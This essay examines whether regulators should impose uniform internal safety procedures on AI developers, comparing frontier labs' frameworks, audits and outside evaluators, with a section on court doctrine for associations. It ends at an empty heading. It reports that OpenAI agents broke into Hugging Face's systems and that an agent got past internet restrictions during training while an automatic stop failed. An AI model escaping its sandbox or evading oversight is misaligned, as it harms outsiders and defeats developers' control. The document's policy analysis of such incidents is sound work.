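# Should regulators impose uniform internal safety procedures on AI developers?

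## The question and the terms it needs

An internal safety procedure is an organisation's standing rule for who must review a risky decision, on what evidence, and who may stop it. Hospitals and airlines rely on such procedures. So do AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies mostly wrote their own procedures. Legislators, agencies, attorneys general and courts now have to decide whether to let them keep doing so and, if not, whether to require the same procedure of every company.

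People who favour common procedures point out that a mistake inside one company can hurt outsiders who had no say in how that company weighed the risk. Opponents expect paperwork and fear that a procedure designed elsewhere will damage whatever makes an institution good at its job. Much depends on exactly what a rule requires and who has to follow it.

### From training to release

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it trained the model and then let its own staff work with it, a stage called internal deployment. Under the definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), putting a model to work on real tasks counts as deployment, even if no customer ever sees it.

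Review begins during training. Developers set its terms in a safety framework, a written policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies, found that all of them provided for evaluations, typically during training as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting. The power to delay or halt is called stop authority. OpenAI used it while developing Astra, after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger runs for future versions of the model for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

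OpenAI also paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes another gate between training and internal use, a blocking alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model keeps to its developers' intentions before staff may use it. At release, reviewers may have a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Reviewers who cannot settle a concern escalate it, meaning they pass it to someone with more authority, up to the board or a public body. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 survey on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's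 Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of the board. The final decision can also fall between yes and no. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes a release with one part held back.

### How uniform, and by whose order

An outside rule can control this sequence to very different degrees. A disclosure duty controls it least. It requires each developer to publish and follow its own procedure, but the procedures can have nothing in common. A required function goes further, since every developer must have a given body or role, such as an internal audit team, though each designs its own. Required steps go furthest. They fix who reviews what, when, and by which criteria, so a developer that prefers another way of working has to give it up.

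The weakness of a disclosure duty is that a company can rewrite its own procedure. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it rolled that commitment back in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A disclosure duty would have made Anthropic publish the new text but would not have kept the old one in force. Publication can still make companies' procedures more alike. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes that courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its peers, so a competitor's thorough procedure could count against a company with a thin one.

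Any of these duties can come from a statute, an agency rule issued under a statute, an agreement a company negotiates with a public authority (such as an attorney general who could otherwise sue), or a court order at the end of a lawsuit. Statutes and agency rules normally cover every company in a class, whereas an agreement binds only those who signed it and a court order binds the parties to the lawsuit. So even an agreement that specifies steps down to the hour won't make procedures uniform across the industry unless other companies copy it or other authorities insist on the same terms.

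The source of a rule also affects how much detail to expect. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of levels from legislation through agency regulation to voluntary standards, with each level filling in the details of the one above. Companies can have a strong reason to follow even a voluntary standard. In the European Union, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to comply with the law itself.

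### Forty-eight hours

Suppose a developer is training a model on programming tasks inside a network that should have no connection to the internet. An engineer reading the logs notices that the model has exchanged data with an outside server. Nobody knows yet how the model reached it, whether this has happened before, or whether other training runs have the same flaw.

Under a disclosure duty, a company's obligations depend on the framework it has published. If the framework promises to halt the training run and convene a committee within a day, the company must do so. If it covers only models already deployed, the company may not have to do anything, however alarmed its staff are. OpenAI (2026) has a similar scope clause in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May to show how its practices line up with Californian and European requirements. The framework's risk processes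 apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases internally", to the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A lawyer could argue either way about whether they cover a leak during training. OpenAI adds that its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements, so its staff might do more than the law requires.

Now suppose the law requires an internal audit team with access to the board. On Tuesday morning the team is staffed and the engineer knows where to send the log, which helps when nobody is sure who should handle the problem. But the company still decides whether the team meets before Thursday, what evidence it needs, and whether it can halt the run over the objections of the head of research. A company could comply with the law by having a capable team with no authority to stop a run.

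A rule might require the company to halt the run within an hour of confirmed contact, preserve the logs, inform a named safety officer by the evening, have someone outside the training team examine the evidence on Wednesday, notify the board and the agency by ten on Thursday, and restart only on a written finding. The company would have little say over the timetable, but it would still have to settle the engineering questions of how the model got out, what to rebuild, and whether to stop neighbouring runs that the rule does not mention. Someone would also have to decide whether one odd exchange of data counts as confirmed contact, and the one-hour deadline gives staff a reason to put off confirming it.

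Something similar happened on 20 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. An automatic stop that OpenAI had relied on failed to halt the run, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They ended the run manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI would have breached a one-hour rule, but the rule might also have cleared up the confusion, which is the best argument for fixed steps to draw from the incident.

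Yet OpenAI's response went beyond what such a rule would probably require. The company paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, gave up training that model, and added blocking controls at two independent layers. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and an inspector who checked only that a safety case existed would not have found the problem.

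### Prescription, performance and management

Regulators in other industries have long distinguished three approaches. A prescriptive rule specifies what a firm must do or build. A performance standard sets a required result and lets the firm choose the method. For example, a car's brakes must pass the braking test, whether or not software helps to apply them. Management-based regulation requires a firm to study its own risks, write a plan for them, carry it out and keep it current. The regulator checks that the firm does this but does not dictate the technical measures or the outcome.

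*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), by a law professor and a computer scientist, argues for regulating AI mainly through management. A general rule requires a fairly stable class of products that cause known problems for reasons people understand. AI does not fit this description because models differ in design, data and training, people use the same model for many purposes, and everything changes quickly. To write a prescriptive rule, a regulator must already know the right action, but regulators usually know less than the firm. For example, a ban on racial variables in AI tools can fail because a model can infer race from zip codes, and the ban may even prevent developers from finding the problem. Performance tests suit narrow tools such as a braking system, but the harmful outputs of general models are too many and too hard to define. The paper therefore favors requiring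 developers to monitor their systems by documenting what each system is for, identifying how it could fail, testing it, fixing any problems they find, and repeating the process.

They allow for some prescription. Where a risk is well specified, a regulator could require a fixed response, such as giving crisis line details to a user who asks a chatbot for instructions on self-harm. They also concede that firms may "go through the motions", so they want audits by the regulator or third parties. As evidence, they cite reductions in toxic pollution and foodborne illness under planning laws. Boeing's mandatory safety management system is a case closer to the present question.

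The argument is more persuasive about technology than about procedure. It gives good reasons why an official cannot specify the design of a safe model, but few why an official cannot require that a named person be told within the hour that a model has got out. Coglianese and Crum also describe variety across self-driving cars, social media and hiring software, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable general models. They leave open how detailed the management duties should be. A disclosure duty, a required function and required steps can all count as management-based regulation, although a regulator that requires steps is again prescribing what companies do, this time in management rather than technology.

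Casper and colleagues instead distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They argue that ignorance about AI's risks may justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Without a duty to keep records, companies have a reason not to, since lawyers commonly advise them against putting dangers in writing, where an opposing lawyer may find them. The fifteen measures that Casper and colleagues propose include incident reports and a duty to document whether shutdown procedures exist, though not a duty to have them. They respond to the complaint about burdens by saying that these are generally far lighter than under substantive rules, and that the major developers have already promised the most demanding measures.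 This is a fair answer about time and money, but it does not address the worry that a compulsory form changes what people pay attention to.

### Principles first, under close oversight

A regulator also has to choose how specific to be. Schuett and colleagues contrast rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, with principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules tell companies what is expected and let officials check compliance cheaply. But rules go out of date, whoever writes them must already know what good behaviour looks like, and they can encourage box-ticking or gaming, as in Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. Principles last longer and let companies, which have most of the expertise, find good methods. However, they leave companies unsure what will satisfy the regulator, are more expensive to enforce, and create gaps in accountability.

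Schuett and colleagues advise policymakers to begin with principles for most requirements, such as that developers reduce risk to an acceptable level, and to move towards rules as good practice emerges. This advice depends on regulators overseeing compliance closely, with access to information and the power to correct bad practice. They say regulators must urgently build up the expertise to do this. Regulators might demand a safety case before each deployment, or even station staff permanently in developers' offices, while independent auditors check that companies follow their own policies.

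The advice rests on seven assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and changing; many safety practices are immature; developers are best placed to improve them; developers' incentives diverge from the public interest; regulators lack expertise and information; judging a practice is easier than specifying one; and companies this large can cope with legal uncertainty. If some of these are wrong, more rules may be better. Schuett and colleagues admit that diverging incentives can count against either approach, since a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles, after the rules proved burdensome and did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. But nuclear officials initially knew more than the industry did.

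The assumption that practices are immature looks strongest for technical matters such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities. It was perhaps never very strong for the narrower matter of who is told about a problem and who can stop a run, because hazardous industries have worked on that for decades.

### Two tests

Any procedure should be judged by two tests. The first is whether it reduced harm compared with what would have happened without it. Fewer injuries, leaks or reckless releases would be evidence of that, but a count of meetings held and plans filed would not. The second is how it affected the institution's own purpose, which for a university is research and teaching, and for an aircraft maker is building aircraft that fly safely. If a procedure prevents some harm by blocking useful studies or taking the best engineers away from engineering, a compliance report is unlikely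 to include that loss.

For AI developers the two tests partly overlap, because some of these companies name safety as part of their purpose. If the only three people who understood the network spent the afternoon drafting a notice to the agency while the leak stayed open, the procedure would fail both tests.

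## How AI developers review and escalate safety concerns today

Anthropic bases decisions to continue developing or deploying a model on a document called a Risk Report. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework since July, its specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weak points, and outside experts usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what happens to the model. They send the report and their decision only afterwards to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public purpose.

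The order changes only if a major part of Anthropic's reason for going ahead is that competitors' models already pose much the same risks. In that case, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, regardless of its release schedule, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so staff may work with such a model for weeks before outsiders read about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this delay matters. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or start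 training runs. A flawed public release draws complaints from users and attention from journalists, but outsiders learn about internal use only when a company chooses to tell them.

### Five companies compared

The table below compares Anthropic's arrangements with those of four competitors. Anthropic's row follows the July 2026 policy. The other rows follow framework texts from before February 2026, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) quoted and scored in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. "None identified" means they found no clear arrangement in the framework, though the company may still have one.

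| Developer | Who prepares the evidence | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | How an employee reports a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Whistleblower policy, with no promise against retaliation |
| Anthropic | In-house specialists, in a Risk Report | Colleagues and, usually, outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve if the case leans heavily on competitors' risks | Named or anonymous report to the officer or another executive |
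| Google DeepMind | None identified | None identified | No named body | Unspecified "corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework | None identified |
| Meta | None identified | Leaders from several disciplines; outside experts "where relevant" | A leadership team | None identified | None identified |
| xAI | None identified | None identified | Unclear | None identified | Protected reports, including to government agencies about imminent threats |

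OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can challenge management, but the company's leaders may decide without its participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check because it can reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic instead relies on one officer, who approves decisions about models, interprets the company's policy in doubtful cases and receives reports of violations. Employees therefore know whom to contact, but a complaint about a bad approval could go to the officer who gave it.

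Anthropic has partly dealt with this problem. Staff can report instead to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and a board member receives any complaint about the officer's conduct. The company promises to investigate, to protect whoever made the report and to tell the board promptly if a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic also published a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who have noticed something odd but don't want to accuse anyone.

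All these channels serve employees who think the company has broken its own policy, but an engineer who has just found a leak needs to know whom to alert immediately. Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company to developing procedures for incidents, including pausing training, and Stelling and colleagues gave it half marks for escalation because of this commitment. The governance measures in version 3.4 include no equivalent, although Anthropic may well keep such procedures in another document.

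### Foundations, trusts and ordinary corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors, and its trustees hold no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, Meta develops models in its own divisions, and xAI is part of SpaceX. Google, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations with no foundation or trust above their boards.

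The Trust's role in safety decisions is mostly to receive information and give advice. Anthropic must brief it regularly, send it each Risk Report and consult it about changes to the policy. In April 2026 the company also gave it the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The policy gives the Trust no general right to stop a training run or a release, although its power to elect directors gives it influence that the policy does not describe.

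Governance scores don't establish that an unusual legal form produces better safety procedures. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks, Stelling and colleagues gave 49% to Anthropic and 35% to OpenAI, which both have unusual legal forms, against 16% for xAI, 15% for Meta and 12% for Google DeepMind. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of legal form from that of their other differences, and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company without such a structure, scored 38%. A charter that requires directors to weigh safety also doesn't specify who reads the logs.

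### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI developers manage risk, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. One researcher scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100%, and two colleagues checked all the scores for consistency. A company received less credit for writing that it "may consider" a step than for committing to it.

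Anthropic came first overall with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. SaferAI revised the study after February 2026 but still scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the figures don't reflect the company's later rewrite of it.

Most companies did reasonably well at describing how they decide whether to proceed. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on that criterion. They did much worse on who might slow the decision down:

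- For having an executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75%, three companies scored 25% and the remaining eight scored zero.
- For an advisory committee, OpenAI scored 90%, Meta 25% and Anthropic 10%.
- For escalation, the chip maker NVIDIA scored 75%, partly because it commits to regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI scored 50%, though xAI kept discretion over every step, and Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10% or less.

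Anthropic has an officer but no standing committee, OpenAI has a committee but no such officer, and each loses marks for lacking what the other has. A company may need both, but the scores don't show whether it does, because Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment appears in the text, not whether the arrangement works. A regulator who turned the 65 criteria into law would also have to assume that companies need both, with heavier consequences for them.

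The study better supports a more modest claim, that for most of the governance practices on its list, at least one company had already made a serious written commitment. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion into an imaginary company, which would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. They suggest that companies may have failed to adopt mature practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If they are right, lawmakers could require some governance functions before those methods are developed.

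A written commitment is still only weak evidence of what a company does. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that reports test results, although it had committed in its framework to share them. Another company might have good internal controls but publish little about them. The study also discloses a conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

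### How an internal audit would work

Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. An internal audit team examines whether an organisation's controls work and reports to the board, so the managers it examines can't suppress its findings. Listed companies and banks routinely have such teams. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what one would look like at an AI developer.

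An internal audit would have five stages. The chief audit executive first studies how the company operates, including who can start a training run and who approves a release. The team then identifies and ranks the risks. Next, it lists everything it could examine, which auditors call the audit universe. The chief audit executive uses that list to propose a plan for the coming months, and the board approves it. Finally, the team carries out the audits and reports the results. Because the plan is based on risk, the team can audit a dangerous system often and skip a harmless department.

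Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. OpenAI's incident of 20 September, when the automatic stop failed, shows how these would differ. Auditors examining the model might ask whether OpenAI's tests had revealed the model's tendency to look for a way out. Auditors of the surrounding systems might trigger the automatic stop and time the response. Governance auditors could ask the staff on duty who had authority to end the run. An audit might have found the staff's confusion about the automatic stop before the incident.

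Model audits need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper, and their findings last longer because lines of authority change less often than models. However, a governance audit alone could pass a company whose committee meets on time but whose network is insecure.

A company would also have to decide what its auditors may see. Organisation charts and policies are easy to share but reveal little about practice. Interviews, incident records, logs and code reveal more, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Employees are easier to trust with secrets than an outside firm, although they may find it harder to criticise their employer. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists and gives different people different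 levels of access.

Speed is a harder problem. According to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of models would be out of date for most of the year. Continuous auditing would keep up, but safety staff would have to spend time answering the auditors' questions. The proposal analyses these options but does not report a trial, so the amount of time required is a guess. An audit team would not have ended OpenAI's run in September, but it would have helped earlier if it had found the faulty stop and the board had insisted on a repair.

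If a law required companies to have an audit team but didn't specify how the team should work, one company could test its shutdown controls every month while another reviewed its organisation charts once a year.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026.

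Anthropic says it dropped this pledge because one company can't control the total risk. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models, which could leave the world less safe. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

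Anthropic has kept part of its old pledge, with conditions. It commits to delay if it has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research had dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic also commits to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

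Stelling and colleagues had already criticised this reasoning before the rewrite. Both OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy had clauses that let a company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors did. Stelling and colleagues argue that such clauses tie standards to industry practice instead of the actual level of risk, so every company can relax a little because the others have. The objection has force even if Anthropic is sincere, because a company that wants to continue will find it easier to believe that its rivals are close behind, and outsiders can seldom check whether they are.

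A rule that stopped all developers would solve the problem Anthropic raises, that pausing alone is futile because competitors continue, so its argument is a weak one against common rules. Anthropic more or less accepts this, saying its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged whether their arguments for safety were adequate. This supports a common safety standard, but it doesn't follow that every company should have the same committee or timetable.

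Anthropic's experience with testing timetables gives some support to opponents of fixed procedures. Its first policy required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had forced teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic had an interest in a lighter burden, and nobody outside the company can confirm the effect. Still, this is a case where a precise rule hindered the testing it was meant to ensure, and Anthropic could change it without new legislation.

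The same freedom allows a company to weaken a rule that is merely inconvenient. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make decisions under the policy, also propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Some changes added outside scrutiny, such as the Trust's new powers in April, while others reduced scrutiny within the company. For example, all staff with regular clearance could previously read unredacted Risk Reports, but since July Anthropic has only had to show them to at least 200 employees. The company lists such changes in a public changelog.

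### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and the finished product. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

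Gyges (2026) disputes the comparison with banks in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR, the nonprofit that Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, is not a meaningful check. Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it would examine. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

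Anthropic announced its arrangements with independent evaluators on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the material would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It adds that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in areas such as customer data and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, METR may also tell the public what kind of material Anthropic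 removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

Those terms answer part of the criticism, because Anthropic can't quietly suppress a finding and would risk a public complaint if it redacted something to avoid embarrassment. But six people can examine only a fraction of what a large developer does, and METR still needs Anthropic's permission to be there. METR can warn the company and inform the public, but Amodei's description of its role doesn't mention halting a run, and that authority stays with Anthropic.

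ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Depending on the work, assessors may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

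The assessors have less access than Altman's pledge suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and will choose which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine's verdict deserves some caution, but the restrictions it cites come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary action, but concludes that the programme does not meet the pledge.

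Outside assessors also have limited time. Apollo will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had only six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

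METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, it has nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope there is "less expansive" than METR had proposed for such assessments. The two chief executives made what sounded like the same promise in September, and each company then decided for itself what the promise required.

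## Courts and the internal procedures of associations and universities

Clubs, churches, trade unions and universities have long had much the same freedom as AI developers to interpret their own rules, and for more than a century American judges have been deciding when to limit it. The cases usually begin with an expulsion, such as a union removing a member or a university dismissing a student, and the judge must decide whether to accept the organization's own procedure or require a better one.

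A judge who never interferes can leave people with very little protection. In the 1920s Syracuse University dismissed a student, Beatrice Anthony, telling her only that officials had heard rumours about her and did not think her "a typical Syracuse girl". She had signed a registration card that let the university dismiss any student without giving a reason. In 1928 a New York appeals court upheld the dismissal.

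### Chafee's four policies

Zechariah Chafee, a professor at Harvard Law School, gave the classic account of when judges should hold back in *The Internal Affairs of Associations Not for Profit* (1930). *Internal Union Affairs* (Mathews, 1961) called it a "pioneer article". Judges at the time usually justified stepping in by finding that the expelled member had lost property, such as a share in the association's funds, or that the association had broken a contract with him. Chafee thought both explanations missed the real injury, which was losing a place among the members of a church or union. That loss mattered far more than a notional share in the group's property. He wanted judges to openly weigh the reasons for and against interfering, and he sorted those reasons into four policies.

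Only the Strangle-hold Policy favours intervention by the courts. It applies when an association controls something its members can't do without, such as work in a unionised trade. A member who can't leave and join another association needs more help from a judge.

Under the Dismal Swamp Policy, judges should avoid disputes that depend on rules and beliefs too obscure for an outsider to follow. Under the Hot Potato Policy, they should avoid disputes so bitter that a ruling may inflame the parties or draw the state into the fight. The Free Church of Scotland dispute had already shown both dangers. When most of the church merged with another in 1900, a small minority refused to join and claimed the property. In 1904 the House of Lords heard arguments about predestination and awarded everything to the minority, and Parliament had to pass an act the next year to redistribute the property.

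The Living Tree Policy is the most general of the four. Associations do most for society when they can grow in their own way, and supervision may do more damage than the injustice it corrects. Put together, the argument for restraint runs roughly as follows:

1. Associations that serve people's working, intellectual and religious lives benefit the public, and they do this best when they govern themselves.
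2. A judge who settles an internal dispute may misunderstand the rules at issue or make the quarrel worse.
3. A member who loses such a dispute can usually leave and find what he needs elsewhere.
4. Judges should therefore stay out, unless the association controls something that its members can't get elsewhere.

The argument relies heavily on the third premise, and the exception in the conclusion covers cases where that premise is false. The second premise is weaker against an agency's rules than against a judge's orders, because a specialist agency knows much more about the industry it supervises every day than a judge who hears one church dispute in a career knows about churches.

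Legislators have also intervened where they thought associations had too much power over their members. After a Senate committee exposed corruption in trade unions, Congress passed a law in 1959 that entitled members to specific written charges, time to prepare a defence and a full and fair hearing before a union could discipline them for anything except unpaid dues. The law set the same minimum procedure for thousands of associations. *Judicial Intervention in the Conduct of Private Associations* describes a growing tendency among federal and state courts to apply public policy and the doctrine of state action to the conduct of private bodies. Under that doctrine, courts treat some private conduct as the government's own.

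### Creeping legalism

Chafee says that interference can harm an association but says little about how. Lon Fuller, another Harvard law professor, offered an explanation in *Two Principles of Human Association* (1969). People can associate through shared commitment, as volunteers in a mountain rescue team do because they all want to save climbers. They can also associate through what Fuller calls the legal principle, in which formal rules of duty and entitlement hold the group together. Almost every association relies on both, but Fuller worried that the legal principle tends to take over, a process he called "creeping legalism".

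Suppose that the members of a research group routinely cover for one another. One of them misses a promotion and complains that the head ignored a clause in the staff handbook. The head follows the handbook to the letter the next time and keeps notes in case of another complaint. Her colleagues begin keeping notes too, and covering for an absent colleague starts to look foolish because it isn't in anyone's job description. Nobody has behaved badly, and each new precaution is sensible given the one before. As an argument against imposing procedures from outside, this becomes:

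1. Some associations do their work mainly through their members' shared commitment to a purpose.
2. Rules can make members perform stated duties, but they can't make members care about the purpose.
3. When one member relies on formal entitlements, the others have reason to do the same, so legal rules tend to spread.
4. As the rules spread, members put more effort into protecting their own positions and less into the purpose.
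5. Rules from outside can therefore damage such an association, even if each rule is reasonable taken alone.

Fuller thought that associations needed rules, but he preferred rules that people had worked out among themselves. In *Human Interaction and the Law*, Fuller (1969) describes associations as having miniature legal systems, which are easiest to see when an erring member stands trial. In *The Principles of Social Order*, a 1983 review of Fuller's collected essays, Atiyah notes Fuller's dislike of the modern habit of treating all social order as "imposed from above". Atiyah also objects to Fuller's claim that it would be absurd for the state to enforce a contract that the injured party had chosen to leave alone. Many consumers lack the money or knowledge to act, and Atiyah calls it outdated to believe that people who need help can identify their own problems and know where to go. A similar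 objection applies inside associations, because a first-year student may not know which university rule an official has broken.

The fourth step needs the most support, since Fuller describes a plausible pattern but does not measure it. Green (2008), in *Inseparability of Law and Morals*, offers a possible mechanism, drawn from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. In a group without officials, a rule exists only if the members generally accept it as a standard for everyone. Once officials make and enforce the rules, members can each obey them without accepting them in this way. Green counts the loss of shared values and the rise of a new hierarchy among the risks that always come with law. He also complains that it never occurred to Fuller that law might have an "inner immorality". Green is criticizing Fuller's general theory of law, but the 1969 essay suggests that Fuller was well aware of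 the harm legal rules could do, at least within associations.

Even so, members can follow a rule because they share its purpose. Surgical teams count their instruments before closing a wound, and nobody thinks this makes them care less about the patient. Shared commitment also has dangers, since people devoted to a project may find it hard to tell their friends that it should stop.

### Fair procedure in California

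California's courts have turned something like Chafee's Strangle-hold Policy into a legal duty. Under the doctrine of fair procedure, some private bodies must give a person notice and some kind of hearing before excluding him. In *Boermeester v. Carry*, Groban (2023), writing for California's Supreme Court, traces the doctrine to disputes over mutual aid societies, fraternities and unions, whose members could lose a share in common funds if expelled. The courts later extended it to bodies with substantial power to keep people out of a lawful trade or profession, or to control the terms on which they practise it.

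A claimant does not have to show that exclusion would end his career. In 1969 the court applied the doctrine to an association of orthodontists. Dentists could straighten teeth without joining, but membership was a "practical necessity" for anyone who wanted to reach the top of the specialty. In 1977 a surgical trainee won the same protection against Kaiser, a private teaching hospital, because he had to finish his training to become a certified surgeon and other hospitals would not take him after a dismissal. In 2000 the court extended the duty to an insurer that had removed a doctor from its list of preferred providers, at a time when a handful of companies dominated managed care.

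In 2008 a California appeals court refused to apply the doctrine to the bodies that decide which producers may share an Oscar, because people can make films for a living without winning one. When the duty does apply, breaching it can be expensive. In the same year a small clinic won $1,131,000 from the State Compensation Insurance Fund, which had arbitrarily refused to admit it to its network of providers.

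The doctrine requires adequate notice of the charges and a reasonable opportunity to respond, which is much less than a trial. In some cases a written reply is enough. The body must also follow its own rules on expulsion. Beyond that, the court said in the orthodontist's second appeal in 1974, judges "should not attempt to fix a rigid procedure" for every case, because the associations have the main responsibility for designing one. This duty lies between a disclosure duty and a required function. Every powerful body must hear the person it wants to exclude, but a hospital and a trade union can do so in different ways.

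### Suspensions and academic dismissals

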